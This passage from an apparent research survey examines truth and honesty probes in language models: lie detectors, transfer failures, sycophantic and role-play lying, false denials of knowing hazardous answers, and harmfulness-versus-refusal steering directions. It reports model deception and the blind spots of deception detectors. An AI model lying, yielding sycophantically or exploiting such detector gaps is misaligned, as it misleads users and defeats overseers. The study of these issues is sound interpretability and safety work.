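| Beijing is in China | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Beijing is in Canada | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Beijing is not in China | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Beijing is not in Canada | +1 | −1 | −1 |

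The product is +1 whenever the city is in the country, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Marks and Tegmark suspected that this "close association" misled their probes. So the two-dimensional "truth subspace" could consist of one direction for truth and another for whether two words are closely associated. If so, truth itself is more unified than the two dimensions suggest.

The matching feature, $t_P$, can also be more salient than $t_G$. Vicidomini took true–false pairs of both polarities and computed the direction along which the members of each pair differed most, without using labels for truth or negation. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$. Trying to elicit truth by picking the strongest feature in such data would therefore have selected $t_P$ instead of $t_G$. Labels on affirmative statements alone would not have corrected the mistake, because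 both features fit those labels perfectly.

### Lie detection with TTPD

Bürger and colleagues used the two-direction model to build a lie detector, which they called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. Its training data are simple true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, on a limited number of topics. Training has three steps:

1. Estimate $t_G$ from the labelled activations, after subtracting the average for each topic and polarity.
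2. Train a separate classifier to distinguish affirmative from negated statements, and keep its direction. This direction represents polarity itself, unlike $t_P$.
3. Score each statement along these two directions, and fit a logistic regression to the two scores.

The last step amounts to a threshold on the truth score that can shift when a sentence is negated. TTPD's final classifier has only two weights and a threshold, while ordinary logistic regression on the activations fits thousands of weights, which gives it many more ways to fit quirks of the training statements.

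TTPD classified 94% of simple statements correctly. A harder test used 52 scenarios in which context leads a model to lie. In a July 2024 summary of the work, Bürger gave accuracies on this test of 95 ± 2% for TTPD, 79 ± 8% for logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for CCS. The published abstract gives 94% for TTPD in these scenarios, and the conference slides of Bürger and colleagues give 93.8 ± 1.5%. A different abstract on the conference's website, apparently from an earlier draft, gives 95% on simple statements but only 82% on the lies. Details that changed between versions evidently affected accuracy on the lies much more than accuracy on simple statements.

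TTPD's generalization from statements about geography to lies is the result most relevant to honesty. However, TTPD measures only whether the model represents its own sentence as true, so it should not flag an honest mistake as a lie.

### Is the general direction elementary?

When Bürger posted the summary of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a commenter asked whether $t_G$ was a basic feature of the model or a mixture of several features that happened to agree in the training data. One of the commenter's examples was a feature for whether a statement is either true or in French, but not both.

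This would matter for the same reason that negation does. Suppose a model has a truth direction $u$ and another direction $w$ whose relation to truth reverses in French. A probe trained only on English would estimate the "general" direction as $u + w$. True and false French statements would separate along $u - w$, so if $u$ and $w$ were equally long, the probe would again perform at chance. Including negated statements in the training data removes the dependence on "not", but it can't remove a dependence on anything that never varies in that data.

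Bürger conceded that the paper could not rule out a combination of features, because nobody can test every change in the data. In defence of $t_G$, Bürger said that it still worked on new topics, new types of statement, the lying scenarios, and sentences that ended in an exclamation mark instead of a full stop. Bürger also agreed that it would take many more such tests to be confident, and doubted whether "elementary feature" was a meaningful category.

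A mixture would be enough for eliciting honesty if its parts stayed correlated in every situation that mattered. There is also some reason to expect a fairly general truth feature. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Distinguishing true statements from false ones helped the model predict what came next, and a linear truth representation emerged. Real text may cluster in this way, since a reliable encyclopedia is reliable on many subjects, but a toy model shows only that the mechanism is possible.

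### Negation across layers and model sizes

Bürger and colleagues measured the two directions at a single layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the measurement at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements about cities. A probe trained on affirmative statements was nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and it worked well only from the middle layers onwards.

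The lengths of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, $t_G$ became dominant and $t_P$ shrank. Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-dimensional subspace occurs at a transitional stage in the model's processing.

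Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in Llama-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and then they aligned. The two-direction equation produces these stages as $t_P$ goes from longer than $t_G$, to the same length, to shorter. This order would also be expected if $t_P$ is a matching feature, because the model would first represent that Beijing and China belong together and account for "not" a few layers later.

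Larger models seem to get further through this progression. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about Bürger and colleagues' six topics and tested them on the negations, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. They concluded that the earlier failures on negated statements were due more to the models than to the probes.

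This is plausible, but the choice of layer complicates it. They tested one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, which is about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. With $t_G$ and $t_P$ about equal, small differences between topics would determine which probes ended up above 0.5, so four out of six is unsurprising. The same model might have passed on more topics a few layers later. A weaker model might then differ from a stronger one mainly in how late the general direction becomes the stronger of the two.

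### Other sentence forms and more varied data

The probes also generalized to some logic beyond negation. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues trained them on all the single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". Every probe beat chance on both, though scores for "or" were lower on three of the topics. As a control, they used a copy of the model with random weights, in which probes that had scored a perfect 1.0 on statements about animals fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, so arbitrary activations were not enough to produce a truth direction.

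They then tested the probes on questions and answers from multiple-choice exams and trivia, and found that the probes generalized effectively and could help filter out a model's wrong answers. Poulis and colleagues later described this transfer as weaker than the transfer to negations, conjunctions and disjunctions. They noted that it is unclear whether the cause is subject matter, ambiguous questions or difficulty.

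Many probes trained on a single question-answering dataset fail badly on new ones. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe scored 82% on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% across eight other datasets, where guessing scores 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct scored 63%.

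Liu and colleagues then collected 49 datasets in 17 groups of tasks. They trained a probe on more than 40 of the datasets and held out three whole groups for testing: sentence completion, short-answer questions and summaries. Accuracy on these unfamiliar tasks rose to about 70%. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples, and an average of ten examples per dataset, or roughly 400 labels in total, was enough for high performance. This is encouraging for anyone who can get only a few labels but can choose which data to label.

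The test tasks were new, so the 70% can't come from adding up a separate direction for each of them. But it is well below the 94% that Bürger and colleagues reported for simple statements, and two features of the method make it hard to interpret as evidence for one truth direction. The probe combined the outputs of attention heads selected from many parts of the network, so its "hyperplane" lies in a larger space than the activations at one layer. And GPT-4-turbo wrote many of the incorrect answers, while the correct ones came from the original datasets, so some of the transfer could reflect a difference in writing style.

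### Dimensionality and what the model knows

Vicidomini argues that the number of truth dimensions depends on what a model knows. The evidence comes from comparing two ways of scoring statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. One is an "axis", the single direction along which the members of true–false pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" differ most. The other is a logistic regression probe trained on the full activations.

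| Statements | Axis AUROC | Probe AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs mixing CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts. Vicidomini takes the wider gap on CounterFact as a sign that truth is more spread out when the model doesn't know the facts. Vicidomini also reports that, within model families, the gap grows with the share of unknown facts. The study covers 14 small models from six families.

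But a logistic regression probe also scores statements along a single direction. The gap shows that the axis wasn't the best direction available, but it doesn't show that truth needs more than one. On the mixed data, one direction chosen using labels reached 0.841. For this model, the difference between the gaps of 0.051 and 0.062 is also tiny. The fall in both AUROCs from common to obscure facts is much clearer, and it can be explained without a change in dimension, since a model can't represent the truth of a statement well if it hasn't learned the relevant fact.

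The large gap on mixed data is better evidence of structure within truth. Vicidomini also computed a separate axis for each category of fact, measured how similar the categories' axes were to each other, and compared these similarities across models. They were positively correlated in all 91 pairs of models, with an average correlation of about 0.8 after adjusting for measurement error. If that holds up, truth has different directions for different categories, but those directions are related in much the same way across small models.

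Leaving out the final full stop could have hidden these results. Vicidomini ended every sentence with one and read the activation there. Without it, the last token was the answer itself, "star" or "planet", and the average gap between probe and axis fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked one-dimensional in every model, largely because the measurement was picking up which word came last.

Even the directions for "true" and "false" may not be exact opposites, which would have a cosine of −1. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found cosines well above that, averaged over 16 models. However, the study's probes also allowed for statements that are neither true nor false. If three classes are equally far apart and each direction contrasts one class with the other two, any two of the directions have a cosine of −0.5. A value above −1 therefore partly reflects the inclusion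 of a third class, and is compatible with a single direction that separates true statements from false ones.

### What "universal" covers

Bürger and colleagues call their representation universal because they found it in Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. These models share the arrangement of a general truth direction and a polarity-sensitive one, but the vectors can't be copied from one model to another because each model has its own activation space.

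The claim also covers topics. Bao and colleagues use six from Bürger and colleagues: animals, cities, chemical elements, inventors, Spanish vocabulary and miscellaneous facts. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) provides a more distant test. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about why people use AI, with a different predominant motive for each copy, such as helping others or exploiting them. They scored claims about these motives along a truth direction fitted to the original model with statements about cities and Spanish words. In each copy, the claims from its own documents scored further towards "true" than the competing claims, and the effect held when the claims were negated. The competing claims can't all be correct, so the direction seems to follow what a model has come to believe, although familiarity with the wording could account for some of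 the effect.

The claim of a universal truth direction covers negation only when "not" is inserted into a simple sentence and the training data include both affirmative and negated statements. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on true and false statements also work on short conversations that end with a lie. The claim does not extend to every task on which a model can be right or wrong, and directions learned from different tasks can be nearly perpendicular.

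## Where truth directions stop transferring

The claim of a universal truth direction rests mostly on short statements about facts the models had already learned. Developers usually face harder cases, such as judging whether a model's own answer to a biology question is right, or whether a response is only what the user wants to hear. Probes transfer much less well to these cases, sometimes because working out whether a statement is true takes several steps, and sometimes because honesty and factual truth differ.

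### Right and wrong answers

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, asked models questions from seven datasets. Four cover general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA and SQuAD), one covers biology (BioASQ), and two contain maths problems (SVAMP and the harder GSM8K). Another language model checked each answer against a reference. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the token that ended each answer, to predict whether the answer was correct. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

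The probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions. Biology and maths were separate from this group, and probes transferred poorly between most other pairs of tasks. The cosine similarity between directions followed a similar pattern. It was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but below 0.5 for most pairs. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59.

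They also trained sparse probes, which use a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The remaining weights show which of the activation's 3,584 entries a probe uses. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared less than 15% of the entries they used, compared with more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

"Orthogonal" is too strong for some of these results. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, and in a space of this size it is about 30 standard deviations above chance. The sparse probes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because when several entries carry much the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest. Two probes for the same concept can therefore easily use different entries. The overlap between two probes trained on separate halves of TriviaQA would be a useful baseline.

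The tests on held-out tasks are harder to dismiss. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially in every case. They then used labels from the seventh task to find the best weighted combination of the other six tasks' probes. This combination still did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task itself, so the best direction for that task lay partly outside the space spanned by the other six. A classifier that chose between 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

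One of Azizian and colleagues' arguments for orthogonality doesn't work, though. They found that the sum of the seven separately trained probes performed about as well as one probe trained on all seven tasks, and they reason that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other. But seven identical directions would add up to the same direction and work just as well, so the result is consistent with either one truth direction or seven.

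When a model gets a maths problem wrong, it often hasn't found the right answer, so its activations may not indicate that its answer is false. The probe then has to rely on signs of difficulty or low confidence, which could easily differ between arithmetic and trivia. The experiment is therefore better evidence about detecting a model's mistakes than about how it represents statements it knows to be false.

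Poor transfer makes probes much less useful for detecting mistakes. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep probes from accepting 30% or more of the wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. With ordinary thresholds, the probes accepted 34% on average. A cautious method designed for multiple tasks reduced this to 9%, but the share of correct answers the probes recognized also fell, from 52% to 24%.

Fabricated citations are another example. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a general truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.434 at telling real citations from fabricated ones in the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3, no better than a probe that used no labels. A probe trained on citations did find a signal, so the model evidently represented something about fabrication that the general probe did not detect.

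### Counting, arithmetic and the wording of the prompt

Poulis and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using statements and changing one thing at a time. Their factual statements were all about the locations of cities, so a harder statement needed more steps but no new kind of knowledge. They also used arithmetic with one, two or three operations. The table lists the proportion of activation variance along each task's own truth direction, at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

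| Task | Example | Variance along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| One negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| Counting two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3.3% |
| Counting five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | 1.1% |
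| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

Truth is far more salient in simple factual statements than in the others. A probe can sometimes work despite low salience, since true and false one-step sums were still separable at this layer. But true and false statements overlapped heavily for longer calculations and for counting five cities.

A probe trained on single facts transferred well to negated facts, to pairs of facts and to counting two cities. With two cities, the model may not need to count, because it can check each one. Transfer began to fail at three cities. A probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the model's ability can't explain the failure, since the second probe could find the information. That seems only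 partly right, because 0.82 is well below the near-perfect scores on easier tasks and they didn't check how well the model itself answered. The harder statements were also longer.

Difficulty seems to have affected transfer more than subject did. A probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of city statement, but one trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. This could help explain why the results for maths problems differed from the rest in the question-answering experiments, though those experiments used a different kind of label.

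The best layer also depends on the task. Probes for simple facts worked from the early or middle layers, while those for arithmetic and longer lists needed later ones. In later layers, the directions for simple facts changed little from one layer to the next, but those for harder tasks changed more. Comparing two tasks at one layer can therefore mean comparing a finished representation with one the model is still computing.

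Adding a question to the prompt also changed the truth directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the resulting directions were almost at right angles to those from the statements alone, though different wordings of the question produced closely aligned directions. Asking sometimes improved transfer. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to simple facts without the question, but with it the average AUROC was 0.96. In the Gemma models, the question instead improved transfer from counting to simple facts.

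Two controls help explain this. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence of the same length changed the directions somewhat but didn't improve transfer. Keeping the question and removing "Answer" gave directions close to those from the statements alone. The full effect seems to require both a question and a cue to answer it. Perhaps the probe then detects the "yes" or "no" the model is about to give, which would be similar for sums and cities even if the steps leading to it differed.

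### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues collected simple true and false statements of five types: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical (99 is less than 100), fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical. For the first four types, they presented each statement as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact." For ethics, they described an action and had the model call it wrong or not wrong. They trained logistic regression probes on activations averaged over the reply, mostly at layer 33 of the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

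They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science or maths question to find out what it believed. Then they asked again, adding an invented biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted this as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agreed with the expert in both cases, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting agreement.

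Llama gave in to the expert only 8.5% of the time, and more often when it had been unsure, so some of these "lies" might have been changes of mind. To reduce this problem, Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the model had been confident. They got much the same results when they kept only cases where it had originally been right.

For "expectation-inverted" lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so the dataset treats those as honest and true ones as lies.

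Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes for each of the five types of truth transferred well to the other types, reaching 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements. They also worked on some existing tests of deception, such as one in which a model conceals insider trading. But on the two new kinds of lying, they scored only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe for it.

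The score of 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying is strange. A probe that followed factual truth should have scored close to 0, because the labels are reversed, and one that followed the dataset's definition of honesty should have scored close to 1. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 when tested on ordinary statements. It ranked a false statement above a true one about 72% of the time, as expected if it had partly learned truth with the sign reversed.

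A simple example shows how this could happen, and why the success of the joint probe is hard to interpret. Suppose one coordinate of an activation represents whether a statement is true, and another represents whether it fits the request. After "Please tell me a fact", a true statement is both true and fitting, so the shift from dishonest to honest is (1, 1). After the instruction to play a dishonest person, the "honest" statement is false but fitting, so the shift is (−1, 1). When a difference-in-means probe trained on ordinary statements scores the inverted ones, the gap is

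$$1 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 = 0,$$

and the AUROC is about 0.5. Training on both datasets averages the shifts to (0, 1). This probe works on both, but it measures only whether a statement fits the request and ignores truth completely.

The real joint probe must measure something more complicated, since it also detects sycophantic lying. It can't be measuring factual truth alone, because it has to rank true statements above false ones in one context and below them in another.

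### Why nearly perpendicular probes can agree

The truth directions for most pairs of domains had an ordinary cosine close to zero, even when they transferred almost perfectly, as definitional and empirical truth did. Ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variance in transfer, compared with 98% for Mahalanobis cosine, which gives more weight to the dimensions along which the test data vary.

This weakens the geometric half of the argument from question answering. Ying and colleagues suggest that the modest correlation of 0.59 in that study reflects a poor choice of measure. But a better measure wouldn't change the probes' failure on held-out tasks.

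In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found the same near-linear relationship in three models and 24 datasets. The datasets also covered gender classification and general language tasks, so the relationship evidently isn't specific to truth. The $R^2$ was always above 0.93 for Mahalanobis cosine but fell as low as 0.06 for ordinary cosine. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested directions from role-playing on several kinds of lie. They found a less exact relationship and a smaller advantage for Mahalanobis cosine, 0.67 against 0.41.

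### What the erasure experiments isolated

Ying and colleagues tested whether the five types of truth also have their own directions by using LEACE to erase one type at a time and then retraining the probes.

Probes for the erased type fell to chance, as expected. New probes for the other types still worked almost perfectly on their own domains, so each of those types had some information that the erased type lacked. The new probes still transferred to some domains but not others, and which transfers failed depended on both the type erased and the type used for training. If the types had nothing in common, erasing one would not have changed transfer between the others. The results are consistent with different groups of domains sharing different directions.

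They used Stratified INLP, which looks for general directions first, to find the two extremes. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next four, all at right angles to it, also worked well in every domain. After removing these, and others that worked across groups of domains, they still found directions that classified one domain well and were near chance on most others.

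Ying and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of a model's information about truth is general and how much is domain-specific. They used a mathematical model in which any group of domains can share its own directions, and a probe's performance on another domain is the sum of the contributions from the directions the two domains share. They fitted this model to the transfer and erasure results, and directions shared by three to six domains received the most weight. Because there are so many possible groups, other weightings might fit nearly as well.

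### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues next tested whether a model uses these directions when it answers questions. They took 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed a question, they added a truth direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

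$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{incorrect}).$$

Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The correct answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one with the specific directions, and about 7% less likely with the general one. The effects were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model was already most confident in the correct answer, and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one.

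The most effective specific directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both right and wrong answers more likely, but it increased the probability of wrong answers more. This would make sense if the general direction is only a sum of specific ones.

Ying and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the specific directions, because SimpleQA tests factual knowledge and many of those directions came from factual datasets. The general direction also had to separate sycophantic from honest answers, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more damage than the general one. A fairer test would steer the model along each direction on a mixture of factual questions and attempts to pressure it. The effects were also small. Steering changed the model's confidence but did not reliably change its answers.

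It seems that detecting dishonesty and controlling it can require different directions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which compares models that deceive on instruction with models that deceive unprompted, also reports that directions that detect deception do not necessarily control it.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues found that it also made the model's representation of sycophantic lying less like its representations of other kinds of falsehood. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on definitional, logical, empirical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. The directions were also less similar in the chat version. These probes used a stronger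 penalty on large weights than those in the main experiments, which may be why 0.62 is higher than the 0.55 reported there.

They suggest that this change might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they haven't tested this by reversing the change and checking whether behaviour changes. The result also depends on the probe, since in two Qwen models the change appeared only with the stronger penalty. Even in the base models, transfer to sycophantic lying was weak, so post-training can't be the whole reason for the gap.

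In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying have much in common. Pandey compared attention heads, which move information between tokens. Across 12 models, a median of 67% of the most important heads for one task were also among the most important for the other. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B increased sycophancy from 28% to 81%, but barely changed the model's accuracy at judging facts. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on factual statements in three models, and 0.61 in a fourth.

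Pandey attributes the earlier failures to probes that fit details of one task, and recommends difference-in-means directions instead. But according to the paper's appendix, the probes with these higher scores used ordinary logistic regression on the full activations. A difference in labels seems a better explanation. Pandey's probes predict whether the user's claim is wrong, using an activation computed before the model replies, while Ying and colleagues' probes predict whether the model's own reply contradicts its belief.

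Both results could therefore be right. A model may represent a user's mistake much as it represents any other false statement, but represent its own decision to go along with the mistake differently. Pandey's results from training Mistral-7B to contradict mistaken users are consistent with this explanation. The model's sycophancy fell from 28% to 2%, but the transfer AUROC barely changed, from 0.844 to 0.836.

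### Limits on truth and limits on honesty

The failures on counting, arithmetic and changes in prompt wording limit claims about truth, because the labels in those experiments depend only on whether a statement is correct, and nobody is lying. The failures on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying concern honesty, because the labels depend on what the model believes or what the user expects. The question-answering results mostly concern truth, although a wrong answer may just reflect ignorance.

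Whether a false statement made in role-play counts as a lie depends on the definition of honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character. Under the expectation-inverted labels, a false statement from a model playing a dishonest person counts as honest. A detector that is perfect under one of these definitions would fail under the other.

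von Klinski and colleagues also found a likely reason for many failures. They tested whether probes confuse truth with following instructions, using questions such as "What is 7+6?" with a request to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. In Llama-3.3-70B, every earlier probe but one ranked the wrong answers above the right ones more often than not, and the exception had consistently reversed scores. A probe trained on simple facts in the style of Marks and Tegmark had an AUROC of 0.07.

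They then trained a probe on simple facts plus questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so the probe could no longer use instruction-following to identify truth. Its AUROC was 0.976 on true and false answers placed after the same role-playing prompt. An earlier detector built on asking the model "Did you lie?" scored 0.328. The new probe's training facts covered only cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, so its good transfer came from a better contrast and did not require labels from every kind of role.

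This is the best evidence that some apparent divisions in truth come from the training data, but it doesn't cover every kind of lie. The probe had an advantage on the formatting test because its training data were designed to remove that confusion. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" detector scored almost perfectly on the tests for known confusions but only 0.171 on role-playing, so there are probably other confusions that nobody has identified.

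Some lies are about what the model itself knows, not about the outside world. Al Zami and colleagues studied cases where a model answers a hazardous question with "I do not know the answer." This is a lie if the model has shown that it knows the answer, and honest otherwise. A direction that only detects the wording of a denial can't distinguish the lies from the honest denials. When they compared only identical denials from Llama-3.3-70B, their main directions, which were derived from role-playing honest and deceptive characters, did no better than the best random directions.

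A direction that contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer worked better. Its AUROC on the identical denials was 0.793, while 95% of random directions scored 0.733 or lower. It also worked on Mistral and barely worked on Qwen, but it didn't work on Gemma. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so topic could account for some of these results.

In the same experiments, changing the layer reversed which lies a probe detected. A standard probe at layer 20 of Llama had an AUROC of 0.93 on insider trading and 0.12 on false denials of knowledge. A probe trained the same way at layer 40 scored 0.34 on insider trading and 0.94 on the denials, so neither layer would be a safe choice for detecting an unfamiliar lie.

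Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, conclude that developers should match detectors to specific kinds of deception. A single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The larger gain is inflated because they chose those probes after seeing the results. However, experiments with synthetic data suggested that the gain is achievable if the kind of deception is known in advance.

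### The spectrum hypothesis and "universal"

Ying and colleagues reconcile these results with the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which holds that a model has truth directions at many levels of generality, from those that work in every domain to those that work in a single domain. A probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of these directions, and it works in other domains to the extent that they share the mixture. Probes could therefore transfer between cities and Spanish words but fail on sycophancy, even if some direction works for all three.

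This hypothesis describes the evidence sensibly, but it would be hard to refute because good transfer supports general directions and poor transfer supports specific ones. The hypothesis would be weakened if no joint probe worked, or if nothing specific remained after removing the general directions, but neither was very likely in a space with thousands of dimensions. It also doesn't predict how general the representation of truth is in an untested domain.

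A truth direction can still be called "universal" if it can classify every domain in a particular study, but labels from a single domain aren't always enough to find it.

The evidence is mixed for domains with no labels, which matter most for weak supervision. Training on six question-answering tasks still left a substantial loss in performance on the seventh, while Liu and colleagues reached about 70% accuracy on new tasks after training on more than 40 datasets. For lies, Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth. More varied labels help, and Ying and colleagues recommend making the training data as diverse as possible, but they warn that a new kind of deception could still evade the resulting detector.

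## Harmfulness and refusal across categories

A probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may be detecting either the model's representation of harmfulness or its representation of refusal. A model might represent the harmfulness of fraud and self-harm along different directions but represent refusal of both along the same one. An experiment that doesn't distinguish harmfulness from refusal could therefore find many directions or only one, depending on which it measured.

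### Judgment and decision at different tokens

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after a user's request to mark where the model's reply begins. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last added token in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models.

At each position, they located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to. At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful cluster, and refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless one. At the last added token, the pattern reversed, with requests grouped by whether the model went on to refuse them. The model therefore seems to represent whether a request is harmful at the first position and whether to refuse it at the second.

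They took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. By itself, this is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, because the direction for a single concept could also change from one token to another. Refusal rates don't distinguish the two directions, since adding either one to harmless requests makes the models refuse them.

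The reply-inversion test, in which "Certainly" means that a request could cause harm and "No" that it could not, separates the two. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| Request | Steering | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Towards harmfulness | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Towards refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Away from harmfulness | No |
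| Make a bomb | Towards refusal | No |

The bomb example is more informative about the refusal direction than the cake example, where the answer was already "No". Steering towards refusal made the model deny that a bomb request could cause harm. If steering had made the model judge requests to be more harmful, its answer would have stayed "Certainly". The direction seems to push the model towards negative words, whatever the question. The name "refusal direction" may therefore overstate what it does, because answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The direction may mostly control the words with which refusals tend to begin.

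A model's internal judgment of whether a request is harmful can be right even when its decision to refuse or comply is wrong. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness clusters to build a classifier, Latent Guard. On harmful requests that used persuasion, it was right 75% of the time with Qwen2's activations, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions as a weakness and fine-tunes models to couple them.

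### Differences between categories of harm

Zhao and colleagues also computed the harmfulness and refusal directions separately for different categories of risk. The harmfulness directions varied more across categories than the refusal directions did. This is the most direct support for the idea that models represent categories of harm differently but refuse them all in much the same way.

However, some of the contrast could come from the choice of tokens. Suppose the shift from harmless to harmful requests has a shared part of length $a$ and a topic part of length $b$, which is at right angles to the shared part and to every other category's topic. The cosine between any two categories' directions is then

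$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

The last token of a request might be "passwords" in one category and "explosives" in another, so its activation should contain a lot of information about the topic. The last added token is the same for every request. If the shared part $a$ is 1 at both positions but the category-specific part $b$ falls from 1.5 at the first to 0.5 at the second, the cosine rises from 0.31 to 0.80. Harmfulness would then look divided across categories and refusal unified, even though the shared part was equally strong at both positions.

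The controls suggested for effective rank, harmless topics and matched harmless prompts, would show how much of this variation is about topics in general.

Maruyama and Pace found a similar mixture of shared and separate parts in Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They computed difference-in-means directions for seven categories of harm at 39 checkpoints. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons were fairly close together. Discrimination and hate speech were further away, and privacy violations were the clearest outlier. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions brought privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to a general direction for harm, but the directions never merged into one.

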